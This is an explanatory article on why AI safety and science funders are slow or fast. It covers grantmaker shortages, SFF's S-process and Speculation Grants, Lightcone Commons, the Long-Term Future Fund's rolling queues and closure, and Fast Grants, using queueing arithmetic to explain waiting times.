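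Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving rates highly might still be short of money. The group may be looking for other funders so that it depends less on one. Extra spending may do some good but fall short of Coefficient Giving's threshold. The group may have become able to spend more since its last grant, and staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting for a renewal that nobody has time to investigate. More staff would help only with the last two. He declined to discuss particular groups, so it's unclear from his answer how much of the gap is due to a shortage of grantmakers. He added that, as far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, which takes less time than finding a founder.

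Another commenter tried to test the claim with numbers. They estimated that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and about 50 make grants, or one grantmaker for every 28 workers, and many of those workers are at companies or in government and need no grant. At about ten people per organisation, that is fewer than three organisations per grantmaker. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the better comparison was with the people who could work in the field if they had funding. The commenter was not convinced, and suggested that plentiful money might mean grantmakers should do research or run projects themselves.

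The ratio is a poor test of a shortage because it counts only people already in the field, and part of a grantmaker's job is to bring in more. But this defence depends on how well that recruitment works, as a third commenter argued. Muehlhauser reported strong success but gave no figures. The CEO also argues in the letter that new organisations take much more staff time at first but can have a bigger effect later. That claim will take years to check.

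Several readers thought Coefficient Giving had caused the shortage itself. It extended its deadline for grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied, but mentioned more than 1,500 applications in a rejection email that one applicant posted in the thread. Muehlhauser answered that recent graduates can do well in some of these roles, but that managers' time is also scarce and the organisation would rather leave a post empty than hire below its bar. Commenters suggested hiring more managers or using part-time outside reviewers, as government funders do. Outside reviewers could help assess applications, but they would be less useful for finding founders, because the grantmaker has to know which organisation is missing.

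### Whether a shortage makes a funder slow

A shortage of staff limits how many grants a funder can make, while slowness is about how long each applicant waits. Little's law, a result from the theory of queues, connects the two. In a steady queue:

average wait = cases open ÷ cases finished per month

If a team has 60 proposals open and finishes 20 a month, the average wait is three months. If it rejects 30 of them at once and then takes on only as many as it can finish, the wait falls to six weeks with the same staff and output. Applicants would find the funder fast, but some good projects would go unfunded. Closing a call is the extreme case, because it eliminates the wait by preventing anyone from applying.

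A staff shortage can lead to delays, refusals or closed calls, and Coefficient Giving seems to have had all three. A former member of its governance team recalled regularly seeing colleagues reject plausibly good enough proposals outright or leave them in the queue too long, mostly for lack of staff. His account supports Muehlhauser's, although both men were arguing that more people should become grantmakers.

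For most of the wait, nobody is working on the application. Technical grants in 2025 averaged less than $785,000, so a grantmaker awarding $30 million a year in grants of that size would handle at least 38 of them, with six working days or fewer for each. An investigation lasts one to three months, and the rest of that time is spent waiting for the applicant, a colleague or a gap in the grantmaker's schedule. More grantmakers would shorten some of those waits, but they would do little to shorten the 50 days it takes to pay a US university, which depend on the university's administrators and on lawyers.

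Shorter investigations and fewer approvals should cut waits and let each grantmaker finish more cases. In September 2026, after making those changes, Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on its impact. If grantmakers spend the hours they save on founders and very large grants, someone with an ordinary proposal may not get an answer any sooner.

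## Pooled grant rounds and the S-process

Scott Alexander cites the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) as a funder that manages without many professional grantmakers. For each round, SFF recruits a small group of outsiders called Recommenders, twelve of whom took part in 2025. They assess the applications together through the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). Each Recommender states how valuable each extra dollar to an applicant would be, and software turns the answers into recommended grants. This gives Jaan Tallinn, who provides the funding, the Recommenders' judgement without giving any of them control of the money. But the method is slow, because no grant is final until all the grants in the round are.

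### How the software divides the money

A Recommender draws a curve, called a marginal value function, for each application they want to support. It shows how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. The curve normally falls as the amount rises, because an organisation pays for its most important work first.

Suppose a Recommender called Ana can direct $150,000 and likes two projects. She values the first dollar to project X at 1, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to 0 at $200,000. For project Y, the value starts at 0.5 and falls in a straight line to 0 at $100,000. The software allocates her money in small steps, each time to the project whose next dollar she values more. The first $100,000 goes to X. At that point she values the next dollar to either project at 0.5, and both values fall at the same rate from there, so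 the projects split the last $50,000 equally. X ends up with $125,000 and Y with $25,000.

Ben now joins with $50,000 and cares only about Y. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has taken part in four SFF rounds, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that recommenders take turns giving to the best opportunity left on their own list. All of Ben's money goes to Y. Ana now values Y's next dollar at only 0.25, so her whole $150,000 goes to X, whose last dollar is also worth 0.25 to her. Ben has doubled Y's grant and added $25,000 to X's, although he has no interest in X.

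One enthusiastic Recommender with a large enough budget can therefore get a project funded even if the others ignore it. In 2025 the round recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation. According to SFF, $1,002,000 came from the Freedom Track, a panel of three Recommenders concerned with AI and concentrated power, and $12,000 from the six on the Main Track. SFF partly offsets this effect with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averages all the Recommenders' curves with equal weight. It accounted for $3.58 million of the recommendations in 2025, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for the research group FAR AI.

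Ana's and Ben's budgets come from Tallinn, who draws his own curves showing how much he values each extra dollar that a particular Recommender directs. The software shows him what different splits of the money would fund. In 2025 he could also adjust the final amounts. SFF had expected the Freedom Track's Recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million. The whole round totaled $34.33 million, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million.

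The S-process has to run in rounds because the grants depend on each other. Ben's money changed what Ana gave to X, so SFF could not have told X its amount before Tallinn had settled Ben's budget. An obviously excellent application therefore waits as long as a borderline one. A Recommender from the 2026 round complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the total budget and its division become clear only at the end, so even Recommenders have little idea what each applicant will get.

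### The 2026 calendar

SFF closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April. It expected to announce the recommendations in September and pay the grants by the end of the year, and it says a round takes six to eight months. In July, the Recommender who wrote the complaint still expected a September announcement, but it is unconfirmed whether SFF met that date. The table compares an applicant who was ready on the day of the deadline with one ready a day later, assuming the 2027 round follows the same calendar.

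| | Ready on 22 April 2026 | Ready on 23 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | the same day | 22 April 2027 |
| Recommendations | September 2026 | September 2027 |
| Money, at the latest | end of 2026 | end of 2027 |
| Longest wait for money | 8 months | 20 months |

For SFF's main round, *T* in the waiting formula is 12 months, *R* is about five and *P* is up to three. An applicant who becomes ready at a random time therefore waits an average of 11 to 14 months for money. The same formula gave about 13 months for an NSF competition held once a year. SFF has one donor and no panels or grants office, but it is about as slow on this measure, mainly because both make applicants wait for an annual deadline.

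SFF used to be quicker. It held two general rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, and moving to one a year added three months to the average wait for a deadline. The review also seems to have become slower. Manifund once waited about five months for a $90,000 SFF grant after asking for up to $1.2 million. Its team put earlier waits at two to three months and thought a change in SFF's process had caused the delay. This is one applicant's recollection, but SFF also planned for about five months in its 2026 calendar. If Manifund's earlier figures were typical, the average wait for a decision, including the wait for a deadline, has doubled from about five and a half months to 11.

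The growing number of applications has added to the strain. SFF received about 200 proposals in 2026, up from about 120 in 2025, according to a reply from the organisers under *SFF is very suboptimal*. They told Recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, which is nine minutes per proposal if split equally among all 200. The organisers asked them to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50. The Recommender who wrote the post thought they had not read any application in full, and said that Recommenders often relied on AI summaries. Zvi Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the suggested 30 hours and still felt "starved for time".

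Even 100 hours of work is less than three full-time weeks, so the reading cannot account for most of a five-month review. Much of the wait comes from scheduling meetings around part-time Recommenders and from the steps after they finish. The Recommender who complained had described the work as over by July, when Tallinn had not yet decided what to fund.

The application form also takes time. The same Recommender called it exceptionally long and thought it stopped promising projects from applying. A commenter used to NIH applications, which can run to more than 100 pages, found it a lot easier. The organisers argued that a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications, leaving Recommenders less attention for the better ones. An independent researcher also needs an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying.

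### Speculation Grants

SFF offers Speculation Grants to fund work faster than its rounds allow. One person can approve a grant before a round opens or while it is running. SFF has about 40 of these approvers, called Speculators, and their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million, all from Tallinn. A Speculator can in principle approve a grant a week after the request, and most organisations get the money within a month of approval. The researcher who was ready on 23 April could, with luck, have been paid by the end of May 2026 instead of the end of 2027. But SFF sets no time limit for these decisions, and it presents one week as a possibility, not a target or a measured average.

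An applicant in a hurry still has to complete the full application, because the next S-process round will evaluate the grant afterwards. If the round recommends a larger total than the organisation received early, SFF pays the difference. Otherwise it pays nothing more. For example, an organisation that received $50,000 early would get another $70,000 if the round recommended $120,000. If the round recommended $30,000, the organisation would keep the $50,000.

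Speculation Grants are also the main way into the round. According to SFF, over 95% of the applications that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one. That figure leaves out applications that Recommenders never evaluated, so it is not a success rate. An application without a Speculation Grant isn't guaranteed a place, though a Recommender can occasionally add it by hand. A researcher who needs no money until the autumn still has to persuade a Speculator within two weeks of the April deadline.

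A grant that serves to get a project into the round can be much smaller than one meant to keep the project going. In the 2025 results, 82 of the recommended projects had a Speculation Grant, and about half of these grants were for $40,000 or less. PIBBSS got $20,000, about 2% of its final recommendation. By the end of the round, SFF had paid out about $6.7 million through Speculation Grants, 19% of the $34.9 million it expected to distribute. The programme gets some of the money out faster, but the median grant of $40,000 would cover only a few months of one researcher's salary and costs.

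### What the settlement rewards

A Speculator gets their budget back only if the Recommenders in the next round value their grants. SFF records each grant as an "impact future", which it later converts into an adjustment to the Speculator's budget. In SFF's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and grants $50,000 to the Beta Institute, which leaves $150,000. When the next round ends, the software values her grant using the Recommenders' curves, excluding Alice's own if she is a Recommender. The most valuable dollar in the round counts as $1, and on that scale her $50,000 grant is worth $33,000, or 66 cents per dollar.

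Tallinn then chooses a total sum for replenishing all the Speculators' budgets. In the example, he chooses three times the combined value of their grants. The software multiplies each grant's value by three, so Alice's settles at $99,000:

$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000

Alice never owns this money. The budget only determines how much SFF will grant on her advice.

The multiplier is Tallinn's total divided by the combined value of all the grants, so Speculators compete with each other. With a multiplier of three, any grant worth more than 33 cents per dollar increases the Speculator's budget. If the other Speculators had chosen well enough to double the combined value, and Tallinn had put in the same total, the multiplier would fall to 1.5. Alice's grant would then settle at $49,500, and she would end with $199,500, slightly less than she started with.

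This scoring lets SFF give 40 people money to spend without a committee checking each grant beforehand. Speculators who repeatedly find projects that the Recommenders value will direct more money, and the others will direct less. But the formula doesn't reward quick decisions, and a Speculator who waits until the deadline can compare all the applicants first. Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, the weeks around the main deadline. Many applications also arrive then, so the timing doesn't prove that Speculators were waiting.

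Applicants who have just missed a deadline, such as a researcher who is ready on 23 April, wait longest for the main round and also give Speculators the least reason to help. If a Speculator funds them, the grant does not settle until the following round, so the money is missing from the Speculator's budget for more than a year. SFF tells applicants that they have a better chance if they submit before the deadline.

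The scoring could also make Speculators too conventional, because they have to predict the curves of Recommenders who change each round and whom SFF may not have chosen yet. SFF points out that a Speculator can still fund unusual alignment research that they think the Recommenders undervalue. But if Alice made four such grants of $50,000 and the Recommenders valued each at zero, she would have no budget left. The settlement also comes too early to measure results, since Recommenders in the next round may be judging a project that has barely started. An "impact future" therefore pays out based on their opinion of a grant rather than its impact.

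The 2025 results give a rough idea of how often the two groups disagreed. Seven organisations had received more in Speculation Grants than the round later recommended. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000 against a recommendation of $85,000. The excess came to $0.59 million in total, about 9% of the money that had gone out early. These seven cases account for the whole total, so it seems to leave out applicants for whom the round recommended nothing, and the true disagreement was probably greater. There may have been around 30 such applicants, since there were about 120 proposals and the published list has fewer than 90 recommendations.

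### Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who designed the Speculation Grants process with Andrew Critch, has twice tried to build a faster S-process. He heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong. Lightcone's Lightspeed Grants programme opened in June 2023 with Tallinn as the main donor and an application form meant to take one or two hours. Applicants had 30 days to apply, and the organisers promised an answer within 60 days. People with urgent projects could ask for an answer within 14 days, and SFF's Speculators could then fund those projects from their existing budgets.

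Lightspeed planned to give away $5 million and ended up organising $9.62 million in grants, which SFF included in its results for the second half of 2023 at Tallinn's request. According to SFF, some of that money had already gone out as Speculation Grants. The lighter process attracted enough projects to spend the money on, but the totals don't show how long applicants waited, so they cannot confirm the 60 days. SFF did not mention a second Lightspeed round in its 2024 and 2025 announcements.

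Habryka opened his second attempt, Lightcone Commons, in July 2026. Evaluators list the projects they would fund in order of priority, and donors can list projects themselves or add evaluators to their lists (Habryka, 2026). When two donors want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to the sums they are giving away. Suppose a donor with $10 million would fund a project up to $90,000 and one with $5 million would fund it up to $150,000. The larger donor pays $60,000 of the first $90,000 and the smaller pays $30,000, then the smaller donor pays the remaining $60,000. Neither gains by waiting for the other to pay first.

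Habryka expected about $20 million for the first round, including about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. He removed several of the steps that slow SFF down. The form has four required sections, and applicants don't need a Speculation Grant to enter. Staff rate and label applications as they arrive, and evaluators can search and compare them with AI tools. Evaluators can skip applications outside their field, as Zvi Mowshowitz planned to do. They can also stay on from one round to the next. Habryka estimates that evaluators will each work at least 40 to 50 hours at first but 20 to 30 in each later round, because they will be updating an existing list.

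The platform plans a round every three months, with applications due two months before decisions and payment within a month after them. The waiting formula gives an average time to money of 4.5 months, less than half of SFF's. A commenter objected that applicants would still wait two to five months for a decision, which seemed slow compared with start-up fundraising. Habryka replied that only the first round needed an early deadline, and that the average wait for a decision would fall to about two months after that. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which he thought would cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

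A faster route, modelled on Speculation Grants, lets a donor give someone a budget to make direct grants immediately. The next round pays that budget back if it funds the same project. These grants were limited in the first round. Habryka wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying, a much more ambitious target than anything SFF promises.

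The first round's public announcement came between nine and 22 days late. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka aimed to announce recommendations by about 23 October, 61 days later. No results had been published by 1 November, day 70, but by 14 November, day 83, Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were decided. That delay is modest for a new platform, and 83 days is still about half of SFF's planned five months. But anyone who applied just after the August deadline was not due an answer until around 23 January 2027, also a five-month wait.

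## Rolling small grants and the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund dropped grant rounds in 2021 and let people apply at any time. Over the next two years, the number of applications grew about fourfold. The fund aimed to answer within weeks, but some applicants waited months.

### From three rounds a year to an open form

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 and was one of the first to make small grants to individuals. Asya Bergal, who became its chair in February 2021, writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that in 2020 it had five part-time managers, who ran three rounds a year with around 50 applications each. The call for that summer's round, *Long-Term Future Fund and EA Meta Fund applications open until June 12th* (2020), described applications as rolling, but the managers judged them only about every four months. People who missed the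 June deadline could expect a response about four months later. They could ask for a quicker decision in urgent cases, but the fund was less likely to approve an application between rounds.

Early the next year, *Apply to EA Funds now* (2021) listed six deadlines up to October 2022 and promised a decision within 26 days of each. An applicant ready at a random time would have waited about two months for a deadline and up to 26 days for an answer, or 87 days in all. One reader liked being able to plan so far ahead, but the fund abandoned the calendar within the year.

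Bergal had pushed for the change. She thought it brought in good projects that other funders missed because they held rounds or funded a narrower range of work. Some people had needed money when no round was open and had moved on to work they considered less valuable. EA Funds now aimed to decide on most applications within 21 days and all within 42. Payment typically came three and a half weeks after the decision, because due diligence took about a week and EA Funds paid grantees in monthly batches. An applicant who got an answer on day 21 would therefore have had the money around day 45.

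In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The number of grants rose nearly eightfold, while the average grant stayed between $35,000 and $38,000. The managers also approved 30% of applications, up from 16%, and approving an application usually takes more work than quickly refusing one.

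The managers typically spent three to ten hours a week on the fund, and EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. One manager put the Long-Term Future Fund's total staff at about 1.5 full-time equivalents. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, that comes to about three hours per application, including checking references and writing to the applicant.

From January 2022 to April 2023 the median turnaround was 29 days. The mean across the fund's whole history was 54 days, though Bergal called that figure very unstable. Linchuan Zhang, another manager, gave similar figures in September 2023, about one month and two months respectively. Even 54 days is shorter than the 87 days an average applicant would have waited under the old calendar. But applicants lost the fixed decision date that rounds had given them, and an answer might come in a week or in six months.

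### Why waits grow so steeply

Queueing theory has a simple model of how a fund can answer most people fairly quickly and leave a few waiting for months. Suppose each manager has a separate pile of applications, can judge *m* of them a month on average, and receives *a* new ones. Applications arrive at random, and the manager takes them in order. The time needed to judge one follows an exponential distribution, with many quick cases and a few very slow ones. Then:

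average wait = 1 / (*m* − *a*) months

The wait includes the time spent judging the application. It depends only on the manager's spare capacity, *m* − *a*, so halving that capacity doubles the wait. The table gives the waits for a hypothetical manager who can judge ten applications a month, assuming a 30-day month.

| Applications arriving per month | Capacity in use | Average wait | Median wait | One in 20 waits longer than |
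|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 days | 4 days | 18 days |
| 8 | 80% | 15 days | 10 days | 45 days |
| 9 | 90% | 30 days | 21 days | 90 days |
| 9.5 | 95% | 60 days | 42 days | 180 days |

If applications rise from 8 a month to 9.5, the manager's work increases by 19% and the average wait becomes four times as long. At 10 a month, the backlog grows without limit.

In this model the mean is about 1.4 times the median, but the fund's mean was nearly twice its median. The order in which managers took applications may explain some of the difference, because Bergal was pushing them to prioritize those that looked especially promising at a quick glance. Suppose the manager who receives 9.5 applications a month marks five of them as promising and always works on those first. Those five wait six days on average, and the others wait 120. The overall average is still 60 days, but the median falls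 from 42 days to less than two weeks, while the slowest cases get slower.

A surge in applications creates a backlog that can outlast the surge. If 13 applications a month arrive for six months, a manager who can handle ten a month ends up with 18 extra cases. When arrivals fall back to nine a month, the manager can clear only one extra case a month, so the backlog lasts another year and a half.

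### What used up the spare capacity

Bergal attributes the delays to both more applications and less capacity to judge them. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did a large grant programme financed by its founders. More people then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. Each decision also became harder, because money was scarcer across the field and mistakes mattered more. At least one manager was overwhelmed with the aftermath. Small changes in applications and capacity can greatly lengthen the wait. If the hypothetical manager receives eight applications a month and can judge ten, the average wait is 15 days. If applications rise by 10% to 8.8 and capacity falls by 8% to 9.2, the average wait is 75 days.

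The managers also had other jobs. Bergal wrote that even very conscientious people struggle to fit in a second responsibility without a formal manager, and she included herself among those whose hours and deadlines were hard to rely on. Rounds had let everyone plan for one busy stretch. Rolling applications saved applicants the wait for a round, but they were harder to manage because they needed steady work all year and created many separate deadlines.

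Bergal had also become a bottleneck. She assigned applications, tracked deadlines and checked decisions on any application that only one manager had read, which by 2023 was most of them. After a manager finished an application, it therefore usually had to wait for Bergal, who also had a job at Open Philanthropy.

Hiring more evaluators was hard because good candidates, especially in technical alignment, mostly wanted to do their own research. Bergal had also found that weaker evaluators added to her work, because she could not tell how far to trust their summaries and so read the full applications herself. The longer an evaluator had been at the fund, the less time she spent on each of their cases, so when evaluators left, as they often did, the fund lost both their work and the time their experience had saved her.

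A former manager disagreed in the comments, arguing that the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise and support them better. SoGive, which had recently run its own grants programme, said that its junior staff prepared most of the decisions. When a junior reviewer wanted to reject an application, a senior one rarely wanted to revive it. SoGive admitted that the extra steps made a fast turnaround harder. EA Funds replied that SoGive had had about 26 applicants, compared with around 1,000 a year at the Long-Term Future Fund, and doubted that the method would scale. The fund's own experiments with junior managers had produced mixed results.

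### The missed eight weeks

The delays came up again in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, where the fund's managers took questions from the public. The fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically in four. The median wait of 29 days was close to the typical time given, but the mean was about two months, slightly longer than the promised maximum.

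One critic called the malfunction severe. He presumed that the two-month average included many easy decisions, so harder cases must have taken longer. He also understood that applicants sometimes had to send several emails, weeks after the deadline, to find out what was going on. He wanted the website to say how long decisions usually took.

Zhang agreed the criticism was fair, promised to correct the website and suggested Manifund to donors who wanted a faster grantmaker. Parikh agreed that the fund should be faster and set more accurate expectations, but thought it compared well with its peers. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it had evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended over 300 grants, mostly with part-time staff. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. An experienced nonprofit fundraiser guessed that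 two months was faster than 80% of foundations, and that three to six months was normal.

The critic answered that the fund was failing to meet a standard it had set itself. This seems the stronger point for applicants, because a researcher can plan around a four-month wait by applying early or keeping a job, but not if the website says eight weeks. Bergal had already strengthened the warning on the application form, which now told people with urgent requests that the fund might miss their deadline and that they should also apply elsewhere.

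A manager objected that it was unfair to judge the fund after its grant volume had grown about fivefold in one to two years. The critic accepted that a temporary surge of that size could cause real trouble. Another commenter thought growth was a valid excuse for a couple of months, but that a fund had to adapt its systems when the growth lasted eight months or more. The queueing example supports the manager to some extent, since a backlog can outlast a surge by a year or more. It also suggests that simply waiting is a poor plan, because the backlog shrinks only as fast as spare capacity allows. The second commenter suggested automatic deadline reminders, but these already existed. Zhang thought that managers found it easier to ignore deadlines once they had ignored one.

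Some of the delay came from a shortage of money in 2023. Zhang said managers were holding applications that would have met the old standard but not the new one, in the hope of new donations. They were also trying to refer these applicants to other funders, which took more time, and he was putting fundraising ahead of replies. Another manager noticed that borderline cases now took more deliberation because the fund was choosing between better projects. More evaluators would have helped with the deliberation but not with the wait for donations.

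The fund probably got faster after that, although the evidence is mixed. In March 2024 a manager reported a 90-day mean of 25 days, but that figure covered all of EA Funds. The Long-Term Future Fund alone had more than 100 applications open at the time. If about 70 were still arriving each month, Little's law gives an average wait of about six weeks.

The next delay came after the decision stage. The two-month pause in June and July 2025 happened because EA Funds was leaving its parent charity, Effective Ventures, and merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism community. Under *EA Funds grantmaking pause runs 1 June–31 July*, a staff member replied to the applicant who was unsure what "processed" meant, confirming that managers would keep evaluating applications but that due diligence and payments would stop. Grantees recommended by 1 June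 had until 10 June to complete due diligence. Anyone who finished on 11 June had to wait at least 51 days for the process to restart, and a measure of turnaround that ended at the decision would have missed the whole delay.

### Why the fund closed

The managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping down and closing the fund. Parikh gives his reasons in *Closing the LTFF* and notes that his colleagues may not share all of them. Few other funders supported AI safety when the fund began, but several now run high-volume programmes for technical work, policy and people changing careers. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them, such as Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

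Muehlhauser had argued that the field is very short of grantmakers. Parikh doubts that evaluators' hours are the largest bottleneck and puts more weight on the field's ability to notice underrated ideas and act on them quickly. He thinks full-time grantmakers find this hard because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical research. The fund had therefore deliberately relied on people who did such work for most of the week and made grants in the time left over, which produced its queues. Parikh still defends the reasoning, but accepts that processing many small grants benefits from dedicated staff.

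Legal complications also delayed the fund's payments and began to affect which projects it considered. Most of its grants fitted comfortably within what CEA could do, but many of those that excited Parikh most were legally complex, such as grants to individuals, and created legal or reputational risk for CEA. A legal check can take as long for a grant of $35,000, the fund's average in 2022–23, as for one of $785,000, so checks take far more time per dollar granted at a small-grants fund. Parikh found himself changing what he was willing to consider to suit CEA's operations, which he calls a reasonable trade for CEA but not one he wanted to make.

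The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of three-quarters, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The remaining $0.9 million went to the successor fund as a seed grant. Existing applicants did not have to reapply, and the fund passed their applications to Lightcone Commons if they had agreed to share them. Although they had applied to a rolling fund, they now depended partly on a grant round. The managers also promised an answer on every open application.

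### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor keeps the open form but changes the staffing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* names Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation, as the fund's full-time head. It also announces a search for a second full-time grantmaker and someone to run operations across EA Funds. Parikh advises the new team. EA Funds chose a new name because he thinks the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which encourages donations and evaluates funds for donors, says it has not yet evaluated the new fund.

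The Transformative AI Fund will typically make grants of less than $150,000 to people starting something new, and it expects grants above $300,000 to be rare. According to its announcement, a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project goes ahead, and larger funders can rarely handle such small sums or reply within weeks. Lundin's team promises to respond "quickly and reliably", but does not want to publish response times "before we can stand behind them", and it warns that the first few months will be slower than normal. This caution seems sensible after the trouble with the eight-week promise, though it leaves applicants without an estimate to plan around.

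Two full-time grantmakers would be a modest increase from the old fund's 1.5 full-time equivalents. At 878 applications a year, they would have about four hours for each, compared with three at the old fund. The bigger gain would come from working regular hours and not having to wait for a part-time chair. CEA is also working on its legal processes to reduce friction in grants to individuals and companies.

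A shortage of money could delay decisions again. The seed grant would last about five weeks at the old fund's 2022–23 rate of giving, so the new fund needs donations soon to avoid holding good applications while it waits for cash. It plans to publish response times in quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026, and asks people to judge it by them. No report seems to have appeared so far.

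## Grants decided in days, from Fast Grants to AI safety

The Transformative AI Fund will not publish response times until it is sure it can meet them. In April 2020, before it had received any applications, the COVID-19 research programme Fast Grants promised scientists a decision within 48 hours and the money a few days later. Its founders were the economist Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu. They had found that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend existing grants on the new disease. The fullest account of the programme is the founders' own assessment of it, published in 2021 in Future, an online magazine linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

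### How Fast Grants reached 48 hours

The Fast Grants application form took less than 30 minutes. A short form matters most when a funder rejects nearly everyone, and Fast Grants made only about 260 grants from about 6,000 applications. At half an hour each, those applications took scientists about 3,000 hours. They would have taken 120,000 hours at 20 hours each, which is what Coefficient Giving estimates for one of its investigations.

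The founders also simplified reviewing by limiting who could apply. Applicants had to be working on COVID-19 already and run their own academic laboratory or research programme. This meant that a university had hired them and had an office that could receive the grant. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that the work also had to be able to help with the pandemic within six months. Reviewers could focus on whether the project was worth funding now, without having to guess whether the applicant could build a team.

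The founders launched Fast Grants about ten days after having the idea. *Another COVID-19-related Funding Opportunity* (Kiser, 2020) forwarded the programme's call to researchers in San Francisco on 8 April. The call offered grants of $10,000 to $500,000 and listed backers who had already committed more than $10 million. The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University that Cowen chaired, hosted the programme and took less than 3% for overheads. Fast Grants used some of the infrastructure of Emergent Ventures, a quick grants programme for other fields that Mercatus already ran.

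Twenty reviewers, mostly early-career scientists from leading universities and laboratories, scored the applications with software that the founders' team had built. At least three of them read every application that won a grant, but disagreement did not hold up a decision, because the founders were looking for projects that one or two reviewers badly wanted to fund. By the founders' account, 10 to 20 scientists and officials review a successful NIH application, in three phases.

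Cowen told Inside Philanthropy that speed comes partly from deciding to be fast and putting the best people on it full time. The full-time effort seems to have been brief, since after the initial setup four part-time staff spent a few hours a week on the programme. The reviewers worked about 20 to 40 hours each, or 400 to 800 hours in total, which is four to eight minutes per application. Rejected applications probably got less time than that, because every winner had at least three readers. The programme was fast mainly because reviewers read very little about each project, and the founders say they put finding promising work quickly ahead of perfection or fairness.

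### The load and the later rounds

The founders expected a few hundred applications at most. They received 4,000 within a week, or at least 200 per reviewer. Inside Philanthropy reports that the programme committed about $21 million to 127 projects in the first round. That is roughly 3% of the applications and an average grant of $165,000.

The founders say that they gave out the first grants within 48 hours. The one case with published dates took longer. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) reports that Jonathan Maguire, a paediatrician at the University of Toronto, applied on 6 April, was approved on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. Two weeks from application to money is still very fast, but the decision alone took ten days, against a promised maximum of two. The dates come from the Thistledown Foundation, which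 gave $5 million for Canadian projects, and its involvement may have added a step. A single case can't show how many applicants waited that long, but 4,000 applications would have made any two-day promise hard to keep.

For its second round, in July 2020, the programme promised decisions within 14 days of submission, according to UC Riverside's *Fast Grants Submissions have Reopened* (2020). The founders explain that later grants often needed closer scrutiny of earlier results, which took longer than the two days that had been enough to identify teams that plainly needed money.

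Fast Grants also stopped taking applications after the first rush, while Cowen looked for more donations. If the form was closed by 1 May, a scientist ready to apply that day would have waited about 11 weeks, until UC Riverside's notice of 18 July, and then up to two more weeks for an answer. The programme planned to close the second round too, once it had enough good applications.

The founders of Fast Grants raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants over 2020. NIH obligated 130 times as much in August 2026 alone. By January 2022 Fast Grants had stopped accepting new applications for lack of money, though it was still backing some projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* argues that private citizens can't keep raising money for fast science indefinitely, and that the sums are too small beside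 NIH's to replace a government effort. Fast Grants shows that a funder can decide in days during an emergency, but it is much weaker evidence that a funder could do so for years.

### Where the universities set the pace

Fast Grants controlled how quickly it made decisions, but it promised to pay only "as quickly as your university can receive it". Maguire's money arrived four days after approval, whereas Coefficient Giving's median for US universities in 2024 was 50 days. The light conditions may have helped by leaving the university little to negotiate. Recipients had to publish open-access preprints and send a one-paragraph update each month, and they could move the money freely within COVID-19 research. But the comparison is between one Canadian grant during an emergency and a median for ordinary times.

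Universities could also delay the research after the money had arrived. The founders funded several trials of existing drugs against COVID-19 and were disappointed that very few took place. They mostly blame institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, and similar university bodies. University safety offices were also often slow to approve laboratory work.

Projects that could start at once gained more. Edward Mills of McMaster University, who received the largest grant, says quick money helped his team begin recruiting patients in Brazil. His trial found that the antidepressant fluvoxamine reduced hospital admissions by up to 30%. John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa, was not allowed to use his cancer grants for a COVID-19 vaccine and says the work would have been impossible without Fast Grants. Bell's early data and Maguire's project later helped each of them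 win a major grant from Canada's health research agency, a slower and larger funder that took over from Fast Grants.

### What the winners reported

In 2021 the founders asked recipients how much the grant had sped up their work. Of those who answered, 32% said by "a few months" and 64% said the work would not have happened otherwise. The founders' article gives neither the number of answers nor the response rate. If half the recipients replied, the true share whose work depended on the grant could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the others' work did, to 82%, if all of it did.

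The 64% is also a guess about what would have happened without the grants, made by people with reason to be grateful for them. The founders think most of these recipients might well have found money eventually, and estimate that the programme sped up some quite important work by perhaps six months. This more cautious claim is also more believable, because it fits an emergency in which NIH still had money to give but was giving it slowly.

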